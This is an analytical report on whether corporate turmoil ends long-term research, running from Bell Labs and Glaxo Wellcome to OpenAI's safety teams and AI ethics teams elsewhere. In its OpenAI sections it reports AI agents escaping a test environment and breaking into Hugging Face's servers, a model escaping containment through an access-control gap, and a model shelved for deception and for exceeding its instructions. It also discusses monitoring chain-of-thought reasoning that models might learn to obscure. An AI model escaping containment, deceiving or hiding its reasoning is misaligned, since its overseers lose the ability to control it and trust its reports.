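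Total headcount would have hidden most of the shift toward short-term research. Bell Labs and its offshoots had 1,200 researchers in 1981, 1,920 in 1997 and 1,570 in 2001, according to the National Research Council. Yet when leaders of telecommunications research met in 2003, most agreed that the work had become too short-term, according to *Report of Workshop on Basic Research in Telecommunication* (Noll, 2003).

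The local telephone companies also set up a shared laboratory, Bellcore, and agreed to fund most of their research there for an initial five to seven years. Hoke explains in *Bellcore May Find New Life After Sale* that the companies became less willing to share research as they began to compete with each other, which contributed to their decision to sell Bellcore.

The break-up of the Bell System may have added more to American innovation than it took from Bell Labs. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, estimate that it cut Bell's own patents by about 24%, or 107 a year, without reducing the number of its most important ones. They estimate that patents by all American inventors in the affected technologies rose by 19% relative to similar technologies, or about 1,065 a year, mostly because of companies that had never belonged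 to the Bell System.

However, the estimate of 1,065 covers patents filed between 1982 and 1990, so it ends just as Penzias changed the laboratory's priorities. New competitors may also be better at producing patents than at supporting work with no obvious use. Linn Mollenauer's group at Bell Labs had spent about a decade studying solitons, pulses of light that keep their shape as they travel through optical fibre. The work seemed far from any application until researchers in Britain invented a new kind of amplifier that made solitons promising for undersea cables. A manager who judged the project by the business's needs in 1985 would probably have stopped it.

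### Laboratories closed after takeovers

Drug companies have moved much faster. Glaxo took over Wellcome in March 1995 and announced in June that it would close Wellcome's laboratory at Beckenham, near London. The site had 1,550 jobs, about 1,300 of them in research and development, and the company planned to wind it down over three years, according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, 1995). Staff were already uncertain during the bid, when Salvador Moncada, the head of research there, told The Independent that they had "not heard a word from anybody".

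Some of the site's research was to continue elsewhere after it closed. Glaxo planned to move research from Beckenham to a complex it had just built at Stevenage, north of London, for more than £700 million. In June it expected to offer places to many of the staff but could not say how many. Fifty Wellcome scientists were to start an academic project under Moncada at University College London, and the project would eventually cost Glaxo Wellcome £10 million, according to Times Higher Education's *Wellcome to Glaxo* (1995).

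The newspaper reporter Grimond wrote that the merged company expected to lose about 1,000 of its 6,000 research and development staff by 1998. Even if all those losses had come from Beckenham, 300 of its 1,300 researchers would have stayed with the company. But according to industry observers cited by Ornaghi and Cassi, the company lost more research talent than it had anticipated.

Falling revenue is part of the explanation here too. Glaxo's patent on the ulcer drug Zantac was about to expire, and Dvorin's *Creating Glaxo Wellcome* says that Glaxo bought Wellcome to make up for the lost profit. Glaxo would probably have looked for savings even without the takeover, but it could not then have closed Wellcome's laboratory at Beckenham. The takeover therefore explains why Beckenham closed better than it explains why the industry employed fewer researchers.

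Dvorin also reports that Glaxo's research managers used the upheaval to revive a complacent organisation, and that productivity rose sharply without a larger budget. If so, the merger had some of the benefits that Michael Jensen expected from takeovers. But higher productivity does not show that the merged company closed the right laboratory, because nobody knows what the Beckenham teams would have discovered.

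Pfizer shut major research operations in Michigan and Illinois after it bought Warner-Lambert and Pharmacia in the early 2000s. Ornaghi and Cassi cite this as a second example of the same pattern, but they give no dates and do not say what the staff did afterwards. The example shows that Beckenham was not unique, but it does not establish whether the takeovers caused the closures.

### A closure with one day's notice

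Microsoft closed its Silicon Valley research laboratory in September 2014 as part of a restructuring that its new chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced in July, with 18,000 job cuts across the company. Researchers learned of the closure on 18 September, the day before it took effect, according to the Computing Research Association's *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley* (2014).

The laboratory, one of 12 at Microsoft Research, specialised in distributed computing, in which many machines work on a problem together. It had 50 researchers according to Computational Complexity's *Goodbye MSR-SVC* (2014), a blog post by a computer scientist, but more than 75 according to the trade publication CRN's *Microsoft Lays Off 2,100 More Employees*. Microsoft Research had close to 1,000 researchers, so it lost roughly 5% to 8% of them.

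Falling revenue is a weak explanation for the closure of Microsoft Research's Silicon Valley lab. A reader who commented on Windows on Theory's *Farewell Microsoft-Research Silicon Valley Lab* (2014) pointed out that Microsoft was not in the same position as AT&T, Yahoo or IBM when they laid off researchers. Microsoft said it was consolidating its west coast laboratories, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Responds To Academic Research Community With An Open Letter*. The company offered some researchers jobs at its other laboratories and said it remained committed to theoretical research. The case is evidence that a restructuring can end a successful group even when the company can afford to keep it, but not that Microsoft had turned against long-term research.

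More than 30 academics protested the closure of Microsoft's Silicon Valley research lab in an open letter. Universities had few permanent posts to offer before September 2015, and the academics argued that Microsoft should have kept the researchers employed until then. Aaronson writes in *Microsoft SVC* that theoretical computer scientists at universities began arranging visiting positions for the researchers in the meantime.

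In *You'll be fine in Silicon Valley*, Welsh (2014) thought the letter was wrong about the researchers' prospects and worried that it would discourage young scientists from working in industry. Both sides could be right, since a computer scientist may find a well-paid job within weeks but need a year to find one that allows the same research. Welsh's worry resembles Shleifer and Summers's prediction that a broken promise at one company makes workers elsewhere less trusting.

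### Surveys before, during and after a downsizing

The people who keep their jobs may also do worse research after a restructuring. Amabile and Conti (1999), in *Changes in the Work Environment for Creativity During Downsizing*, could measure this because they had already surveyed staff at an American electronics company with more than 30,000 employees for another study in January 1993. About four months later, its chairman announced that the company had to cut 12% to 15% of its workforce because of disappointing profits and a shift in its main market.

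The first survey had 455 respondents, and three repeats had 102, 87 and 110. Staff rated statements about their work from 1 (never or almost never true) to 4 (always or almost always true).

| Average rating | Before (January 1993) | During (July 1994) | As the cuts ended (December 1994) | Afterwards (May 1995) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 2.73 | 2.35 | 2.49 | 2.54 |
| Productivity | 2.91 | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.87 |
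| Challenging work | 2.95 | 2.64 | 2.72 | 2.74 |
| Support from colleagues | 3.07 | 2.71 | 2.95 | 2.92 |
| Sufficient resources | 2.78 | 2.58 | 2.68 | 2.89 |

Five months after the cuts ended, productivity had recovered about four-fifths of its loss but creativity only half, even though staff by then thought they had better resources than before the downsizing.

Company records give some support to the ratings. Between the year the downsizing began and the year it ended, the number of employees fell by 15% and the number of inventions they reported to the company fell by 24%, a drop of about 11% per person. Patent applications fell only about as much as the workforce, perhaps because they take longer to prepare and some were based on earlier work.

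Creativity was lower among people who expected more cuts in their department or whose work group had lost members. Cuts that had already happened made little difference by themselves. Together, the three factors explained only 4% of the variation in creativity ratings. If the same is true of AI companies, a series of small reorganisations, each followed by rumours of another, could do more harm than a single large one.

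Amabile and Conti report relationships and do not claim to have found causes. They studied one company and had no similar company for comparison, so the shift in its market could have lowered morale even without the job cuts. Each survey also used a different random sample, so the average would have fallen if the most creative people had left, even if nobody who stayed had changed.

One recommendation is that companies finish cuts quickly and then promise a period without more. This seems to conflict with what departing researchers need, since three years' notice at Beckenham gave people far more time to find suitable work than one day's notice at Microsoft. A company could meet both needs by announcing all the cuts at once but letting those affected stay until they find another research post.

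### The decline of science at other companies

Bell Labs might have shrunk even if AT&T had never been broken up, because large American companies in many industries withdrew from scientific research in the same decades. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018), in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, matched more than 450,000 scientific articles to over 4,000 listed companies between 1980 and 2006. Among companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s, the number of articles fell by about 25% per decade, from about 19 a year to 14. The decline was mainly in the best journals and most-cited work, and the number of patents rose.

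The value placed on companies' existing scientific capability fell, both on the stock market and in acquisition prices. If research had merely become more expensive, companies should have published less, but that value should have risen. Arora and colleagues conclude that doing science in-house had become less profitable, although inventors still relied on science as much as before. One possible reason is that companies could more easily buy inventions from universities and start-ups.

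Pressure from investors is another possible reason, and it would fit Stein's argument about takeover threats, but the threat of a hostile takeover or a falling share price is unlikely to be the main cause. Arora and colleagues found that publications declined about as fast at private European companies, whose owners have much less to fear from either, as at listed ones.

IBM replaced its chief executive in 1993 but was neither taken over nor broken up. Between 1992 and 2006, the number of articles its scientists published each year fell from 1,212 to 602, while its annual patents rose from 853 to 3,626. In 1989, IBM had begun requiring its scientists to earn between a quarter and half of their assessment points through patents. The shift from articles to patents fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory that people neglect work that managers do not reward, although IBM also made its research more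 commercial in other ways. Many researchers left during the 1990s, and one of them wrote in Communications of the ACM that IBM's research division "never fully recovered".

The general trend gives a rough estimate of what would have happened to Bell Labs without the break-up. If its staff of about 350 physical scientists in the late 1970s had shrunk by 25% per decade, about 180 would have remained in 2001. In fact there were about 60, so the general trend could account for more than half of the loss. This estimate probably understates the effect of turmoil, because some of the companies behind the trend went through takeovers and restructurings of their own. It also assumes that staff numbers fell at the same rate as publications, which may not be true.

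## The record at OpenAI, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI disbanded its main long-term safety team only six months after its board dismissed the chief executive, whereas research priorities at Bell Labs changed more than six years after the break-up of the telephone monopoly. The boardroom fight was not the only possible cause, since OpenAI was also turning into a much larger commercial company, and some of its safety researchers had lost confidence in its leaders before the fight began.

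### Superalignment and the boardroom fight

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. The team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and run it on vast amounts of compute. It also planned to deliberately train some models to misbehave, to test whether its methods would catch them. OpenAI presented this work as an addition to its existing efforts to make products like ChatGPT safe. But Leike said that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined the new one, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

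The board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023. Ilya Sutskever, who sat on the board and led the Superalignment team with Leike, voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter calling for Altman's return, and he was back within a week. Sutskever lost his board seat. He did not formally leave OpenAI until May 2024, but he never came back to work there, according to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. Leike resigned the same week Sutskever left. OpenAI then told the rest of the team, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

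### Later reorganisations

| Date | Change | Work affected |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | OpenAI disbands AGI Readiness, and its leader, Miles Brundage, resigns | Advice on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work |
| October 2025 | OpenAI's business becomes a public benefit corporation | None directly |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbands Mission Alignment after 16 months | Included projects from AGI Readiness |
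| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, leaves, and safety teams move under a research leader | Safety training and testing of OpenAI's models |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI reportedly breaks up its Preparedness team, which it denies | Assessment of catastrophic risks |

Superalignment was the only one of these teams whose main job was clearly long-term safety research. The later changes are therefore weaker evidence about such research than one would expect from their number.

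Brundage's resignation seems to have had little to do with the boardroom fight. He had been one of the first to sign the letter supporting Altman, and OpenAI offered to support his later work. He wanted to publish more freely, and wrote that OpenAI's constraints had "become too much" for him. Kokotajlo told Goldman of a similar "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. Such limits are another reason not to judge OpenAI's safety research by how much it publishes.

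Mission Alignment took over some of its projects from AGI Readiness, which had dealt largely with policy, so The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* is misleading when it calls the team the successor to Superalignment. When OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, it gave the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. He had left the company by August.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given responsibility for biological risks, cyberattacks and other dangers to senior staff in existing teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI does not dispute this, but says that these people all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain, and that the Preparedness team still exists. Nobody appears to have lost a job. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, now studies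 the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, which may be closer to long-term research than his old job was.

### Three dismissals in October 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni worked on the company's investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked for an independent review. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed both, along with Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team, as Forlini reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

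CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct by the three researchers. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information the researchers were accused of mishandling.

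Korbak says OpenAI told him, though never in writing, that it dismissed him because of the way he had communicated with METR. Wang says the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three of them for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter on 8 October, they all denied leaking concerns to the press about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

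Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher who tells an outside reviewer too much may break a confidentiality rule and still be acting for safety's sake. Nobody outside the company can judge this without knowing what the researchers shared.

The effect on their former colleagues may not depend much on who is right. In Ederer and Manso's lemonade experiment, the threat of dismissal made people explore less, even though they knew exactly how much profit they needed to keep their jobs. OpenAI's staff may not know what the three did wrong, so cautious people could avoid more than the rules require, including honest conversations with outside reviewers. Balesni had also been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor advanced models. That work is closer to long-term research than investigating a break-in, and OpenAI would need someone else to continue it.

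### How many people left

The best-known figure for attrition at OpenAI comes from Kokotajlo. In August 2024 he told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety there and only about 16 were left, a loss of nearly half within months. Goldman names ten people who left, including Sutskever, Leike and co-founder John Schulman, so much of the decline doesn't rest on Kokotajlo's memory. The starting figure of 30 is from his memory, and another insider might have defined "AGI safety" differently.

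Some of these people would have left anyway. Of the 29 OpenAI authors on four papers that Brundage helped write in 2019 and 2020, only five were still at the company in October 2024, which means roughly 30% left each year. At that rate, about six of the 30 AGI safety staff would have left in the first eight months of 2024, so the other eight departures would need another explanation. The comparison is rough because the 29 may include some people twice, and several of them left together to found Anthropic. If they also left over safety, the 30% overstates ordinary turnover.

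OpenAI was also growing fast, from about 770 employees at the time of the boardroom fight to about 1,700 by October 2024. AGI safety staff fell from about 4% of the company to about 1%. Their share would have fallen below 2% even if all 30 had stayed, so most of the decline came from hiring elsewhere in the company.

Kokotajlo told Goldman that people had been "individually giving up" over the course of 2024, which suggests a slow decline rather than a walkout. That pattern is consistent with researchers waiting to see whether conditions improved after Altman's return, but also with a gradual turn towards products.

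The public statements of people who left OpenAI do not fully explain why they left. Until May 2024, the company asked departing staff to sign agreements with a clause that let it take back their shares if they criticised the company or even acknowledged that the clause existed. Altman said he had not known about the clause and that OpenAI had never enforced it. Former staff could not have been sure that it would go unenforced, so the silence of those who left before May 2024 is poor evidence that they were content.

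People outside the safety teams also left OpenAI in 2026. Business Insider counted 12 executives who had left that year by August, according to The Next Web, and OpenAI had lost at least seven researchers to Meta in 2025. If safety staff were leaving at the same rate as everyone else, the cause would more likely be company-wide, but no one has published a comparison of the two rates.

### What the 20% pledge meant

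OpenAI promised the Superalignment effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This could mean 20% of all the compute OpenAI uses in each of the four years, or 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, which is 5% of that compute a year.

The gap between the readings widens as the company grows. Suppose OpenAI's total compute is 100 units in the first year, equal to the 2023 stock, and triples each year after, the rate at which Epoch AI estimates its compute spending grows.

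| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four-year total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total compute | 100 units | 300 units | 900 units | 2,700 units | 4,000 units |
| Share if the pledge means 20% of each year's compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 units |
| Share if it means 20% of the 2023 stock over four years | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 units |

The pledge is 40 times as large under the first reading as under the second. The words "to date" favour the second, but much of the public understood the pledge in the first sense. The South China Morning Post reported that the mission would take up a fifth of OpenAI's compute, and Leike himself wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

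One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team whether the promise meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Under that last arrangement, the team could have received 1% of the 2023 stock before the team closed and still have been on schedule.

The widely repeated claim that OpenAI never delivered the compute depends on how its pledge is read. All six of Kahn's sources said the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. This is good evidence that OpenAI fell short of the generous readings, but the sources did not say how much the team received, so their accounts don't settle whether the team was ahead of or behind what the smallest readings required. OpenAI could also point out that it had promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligent systems, and expected many teams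 to contribute. It did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

### When the refusals began

OpenAI divided compute among its teams every quarter. Between allocations, researchers could request extra capacity, known inside the company as "flex" compute. Kahn's sources said managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

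Five of the six sources said the problem got worse after the boardroom fight. The sixth disagreed, saying it had troubled the team from the beginning. These accounts can largely be reconciled, since a problem must already exist to get worse. Most likely, the refusals began before November 2023 and did more damage afterwards. In May 2024, Leike complained that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for "the past few months", which is also consistent with the problem getting worse after the fight.

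According to the sources, the Superalignment team lost arguments about compute after November because Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to win them, was gone. Guenzel and Liu's study of drug trials suggested that a project is less likely to be cancelled while the executive who started it is still in charge. Superalignment similarly lost its sponsor, who had also been on the losing side of a fight with the chief executive.

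However, compute may have become scarcer for everybody. Suppose managers refused 40% of the safety team's flex requests before November and 70% afterwards, while refusals to other research teams rose from 30% to 55%. The difference-in-differences estimate of the fight's effect would then be only five of the 30 extra percentage points. These numbers are invented. The real ones are not public, so five people's impression that things got worse cannot show how much worse they got for this team in particular.

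The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares, so outsiders cannot check how close each was to the decisions. One source said the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas, but nobody can examine the experiments it did not run. The team published its work on supervising a strong model with a weak one in December 2023, only weeks after the fight, but most of that research must have been done earlier.

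Compute was still scarce in 2026. In September, OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because demand for Astra was using up its capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). When a company turns away paying customers because it lacks chips, any chips it uses for research without a product could have brought in revenue instead.

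### Teams that had nothing to do with safety

OpenAI also gave up other long-term work. In 2026 it dropped Sora, its video generation app, and closed OpenAI for Science, a group that applied AI to scientific research. In November it broke up its robotics team, as Shao reports in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (2026). The team's researchers joined the main research organisation under Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and its applied and hardware staff moved to a group under Greg Brockman, the president.

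OpenAI's reasoning about robotics was similar to what it had said about safety in July. It told Shao that its general-purpose models could now control robots directly, so the specialists should work alongside the people who build those models. It said the move was meant to speed up robotics. The company may believe this, but it was also short of money. It had reportedly made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the most recent quarter, and was preparing for a possible stock market listing in early 2027. Altman had told staff in 2025 to abandon "side quests", and Shao writes that OpenAI dropped Sora and other projects to free computing resources for more profitable work.

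These closures weaken the case that OpenAI singled out safety in 2026. They also weaken the case that turmoil was the cause, because OpenAI evidently stops long-term programmes in calm years too. It closed an earlier robotics team in 2020, three years before the boardroom fight.

The comparison works less well for 2024. OpenAI closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness before Altman's instruction about side quests, and it set up a new robotics team in the same year. A general retreat from long-term work cannot explain why the company started one long-term programme while ending another. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to return to robotics that it lacks for safety research. Altman hopes to show a humanoid robot to the public in 2027, and if the company expects to sell robots, it will eventually need robotics researchers.

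### More testing, but perhaps not more research

After Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman openly set out their own view of safety. As Kahn describes it, they wanted much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical approaches to making future models safe. By the definitions used in this report, that is a reprioritisation away from long-term safety research.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors models during training and evaluation. The system needs additional compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute it monitors, meaning the compute used to run the models rather than adjust them. The figure matches the 2023 pledge only by coincidence. The company uses this additional compute to keep current runs under control, and none of it has to go to research on future systems.

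Laws also support this kind of work. OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May that links its safety practices to legal requirements in California and the European Union. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any large reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Cutting the staff who produce such documents could put the company in breach of its duties or delay its next model, but cutting a four-year project on scalable oversight would carry neither risk.

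OpenAI's total safety spending could therefore have grown substantially between 2023 and 2026 even if its spending on long-term research fell. OpenAI does not publish the two figures separately.

The two kinds of work depend on each other. The monitoring system reads a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs of trouble. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fortune (2026) that the company had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that the reasoning does not always accurately describe a model's motives. It is a long-term research problem to find out when it can be trusted and what could replace it. If OpenAI neglects that work, its expensive monitoring may become less reliable as models improve.

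### Evidence that safety kept its influence

OpenAI continued long-term research after closing its Superalignment team in May 2024. The next month, it published a study that used sparse autoencoders to look inside GPT-4, but Sutskever and Leike were among the authors, so the study mostly reflects the period before the closure. Better evidence came in November 2025, when OpenAI researchers described small models they had built with very few internal connections to make it easier to trace how the models work. This interpretability research had no obvious product.

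The company also delayed its most valuable work. In August 2026 it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety. It was moving its research to more secure systems at the time, and moved safety and alignment work first while much other work waited. In 2023 and 2024, by contrast, the Superalignment team had repeatedly failed to get extra capacity.

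A second pause began after 20 September, when a research model found a gap in the internet access controls and escaped its restricted environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as planned (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). The model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task. Jackson, in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), gives the company "a fair bit of credit" for the decision but argues that such decisions should not be left to a private company.

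A company that had stopped caring about safety would hardly have made such costly decisions. But OpenAI was under unusual pressure at the time. It announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The pauses also followed escapes by its models, so they show that the company will act on a danger it has already observed. Long-term research concerns dangers that nobody has observed yet, so the pauses are only indirect evidence that OpenAI supports such research.

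### Safety staff inside the research organisation

When Heidecke left in July 2026, Chen placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Chen told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. According to The Next Web, critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less power to delay a product.

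Others had made Chen's argument earlier. In 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that several AI safety experts thought it might have been a mistake to separate Superalignment from OpenAI's other researchers, because separation can set the two groups against each other. Superalignment's history gives them some support. The team had its own name and leaders and a public promise of compute, but it was not independent, because it still had to ask other managers for chips.

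Only two months after the reorganisation, OpenAI shelved a major model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did poorly in alignment tests. Jain, who by then led safety systems, explained the decision publicly. This also counts in favour of Chen's structure, but one case is weak evidence, particularly as the model might have failed the same tests under the old structure.

Chen's argument is also mainly about influence over models and launches, which pre-release testing needs. Long-term research needs time and compute, and under a single leader it competes with the next model for both. A vice president with one budget for research and safety can move chips from one to the other without justifying it to anyone outside the department. The arrangement could therefore make testing more effective but long-term research easier to cut.

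### Turmoil, money or disagreement

If the board had never dismissed Altman, managers would probably still have turned down some of Superalignment's requests, since at least one insider remembers refusals from the start, and Leike and Kokotajlo would still have had doubts about the company. But Sutskever would probably still have been there to argue for the team's compute, and three board members who focused on safety might have kept their seats. Kokotajlo told Goldman that losing those members "sort of sealed the deal". The board fight probably made Superalignment end sooner, and the team might have survived without it.

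The fight was about trust as well as safety. Murati, who briefly replaced Altman as chief executive, testified in 2026 that her concern had been Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). Distrust of this kind can hurt a long research programme even if everyone agrees on how dangerous AI is. Such a programme depends on the sort of unwritten promises that Shleifer and Summers described, and researchers have little reason to rely on a promise of compute in the fourth year if they doubt what they are told about the next quarter.

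Commercial pressure grew throughout this period. According to Fortune (2024), many of OpenAI's early staff had come from AI research or safety, but by May 2024 its new recruits often came from product, sales and marketing. In October 2024, investors gave the company $6.6 billion on condition that it changed its legal form.

The conversion itself, a year later, is harder to link to any loss of research. OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints its directors. The next safety team to close, four months afterwards, was Mission Alignment, which did little technical research. Critics had expected worse, and in June 2025 two watchdog groups published *The OpenAI Files*, a long collection of concerns about governance and safety culture, which Fortune (2025)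 summarised. Elon Musk, a co-founder, had already sued the company, alleging that it had betrayed its nonprofit mission, and the case went to trial in April 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). If the conversion did harm research, much of the harm may have come beforehand, while OpenAI was trying to satisfy its investors, so comparing the company just before and just after October 2025 would not show it.

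Financial pressure explains more of what happened in 2026 than governance turmoil does. OpenAI was cutting or merging teams across the company ahead of a listing, and nobody inside had recently fought Altman for control. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. The pauses are consistent with that, but they concern the pace of training, not which research survives cuts. The October dismissals fit neither explanation well. They came out of a dispute about trust and information, and the two sides disagree about whether it also concerned safety.

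The Superalignment team's quarterly compute budgets would help distinguish between these explanations for 2024 more than any further testimony. If the team received about 5% of the 2023 computing stock a year, OpenAI was keeping a modest version of its promise, and the researchers had hoped for more than the company meant to give. If it received much less, a chip shortage would be a poor explanation, because 5% of the 2023 stock would soon have been a very small part of what OpenAI owned. If the team's budget fell sharply in the first quarter of 2024 while other research teams kept theirs, the boardroom fight would be the most likely cause.

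## The record at other AI companies

Google merged its two main AI research groups in April 2023, and its long-term safety team grew afterwards, so turmoil doesn't always end such research. It is harder to say how often it does, because most of the teams that other companies closed worked on ethics or the safety of current products, and some of the companies with the most turmoil had little long-term safety research to lose.

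Closing a team is itself a reorganisation, so if every reorganisation counted as turmoil, turmoil would seem to have caused almost every closure. A fair comparison counts a change as turmoil only if it affected owners, leaders or whole divisions, not just the team that closed.

### Google after the merger

The merger put DeepMind and Google Brain under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. He told staff that they needed to work with "greater speed" and simplify how they made decisions (Google DeepMind, 2023). *Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in AI. A company in that position might well have taken people away from research that wasn't tied to a product.

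*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) reports that Google DeepMind's main long-term safety team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in roughly the first seven months of 2024, or about 90% in total. These figures include staff working on interpretability and scalable oversight, but also staff who test current models for dangerous capabilities.

The figures don't cover the years before the merger, so they don't show whether it sped up or slowed the team's growth. They also don't separate new recruits from people who transferred from Google Brain, who would have enlarged the team without adding anyone to the field.

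DeepMind's safety team also kept its supporters. Hassabis was in charge after the merger, and Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, was the team's executive sponsor in 2024. OpenAI's Superalignment team, by contrast, lost Sutskever's influence after the boardroom fight. For DeepMind's staff, the merger hardly changed who was in control, but safety researchers at Google Brain may have had a different experience.

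A larger change in the team's work came later, without new turmoil. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar write that the team used to avoid working on the everyday priorities of Gemini, Google's main family of models, because that work took a lot of effort and seemed to reveal little about future dangers. The team now has a group that works with the Gemini teams to get its projects into the commercial models. The interpretability researchers had already moved most of their effort away from sparse autoencoders after mainly negative results on practical tasks.

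Some of this is a shift in priorities towards current products, for which Shah and Farquhar give scientific reasons. They think the models that will speed up AI research may arrive soon and will resemble today's, so progress on current models should carry over. That may be right, although one would not expect employees to discuss commercial pressure in a public summary.

The older work on debate between AI models also continued. In 2024 the team was trying to fix a weakness in the method. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard ones and hide an error among them, where an honest opponent may not find it. The team has since published a version in which the opponent only has to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The dishonest debater must then say which estimate is wrong, but cannot, because the argument has become too complicated for both debaters. Most of the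 oversight group's effort now goes into unpublished debate experiments, which a count of papers would miss.

### Ethics teams at Twitter, Microsoft and Meta

Within about a week of taking over Twitter in 2022, Elon Musk laid off the team that studied whether its algorithms were fair and transparent. Former members announced the layoffs on 4 November, Gizmodo reported, and VentureBeat wrote that the whole team was gone. Before the takeover, Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* had pointed out that any executive or board member could easily argue against paying for such work. The team's leader, Rumman Chowdhury, later said that staff had been "rightfully worried" about the change of leadership, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2023).

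The takeover clearly ended this team, but Musk may not have singled it out. Twitter lost about 80% of its workforce within months, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Wayt reports in *The Twins Pushing Elon Musk's Plans to Replace X Staff With Grok* that the number of engineers fighting spam and illegal content fell by a similar proportion, from more than 100 to fewer than 20. Cuts on that scale could have eliminated a small team with no product even if nobody had targeted it.

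Microsoft closed a similar team without a change of owner or chief executive. Its ethics and society team had about 30 people in 2020. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* reports that the company cut the team to about seven in October 2022 and closed it on 6 March 2023. John Montgomery, a vice president, told the team in October that senior leaders wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". He also said that the team was not going away. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and said its overall investment in the area was increasing.

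Meta closed two such teams while Mark Zuckerberg remained in charge. In September 2022 it disbanded its Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen people, according to Fortune (2022). In November 2023 a spokesperson confirmed that Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team, according to Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023). Most of the second team moved to Meta's generative AI product division, and Verdict attributes the change to a plan to put more resources there.

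Competition to release products explains the closures of Microsoft's ethics team and Meta's Responsible AI team better than turmoil does. It may also have hurt ethics teams more than it would hurt long-term safety research. Microsoft's team had warned that the company's new image generator could copy living artists' styles, and had suggested blocking prompts containing their names. Employees say Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without doing so, though Microsoft says it made other changes first. A team that asks for changes just before a launch is an obstacle to managers in a hurry. A scalable oversight team seldom asks for such changes, but managers can also close it without affecting the launch.

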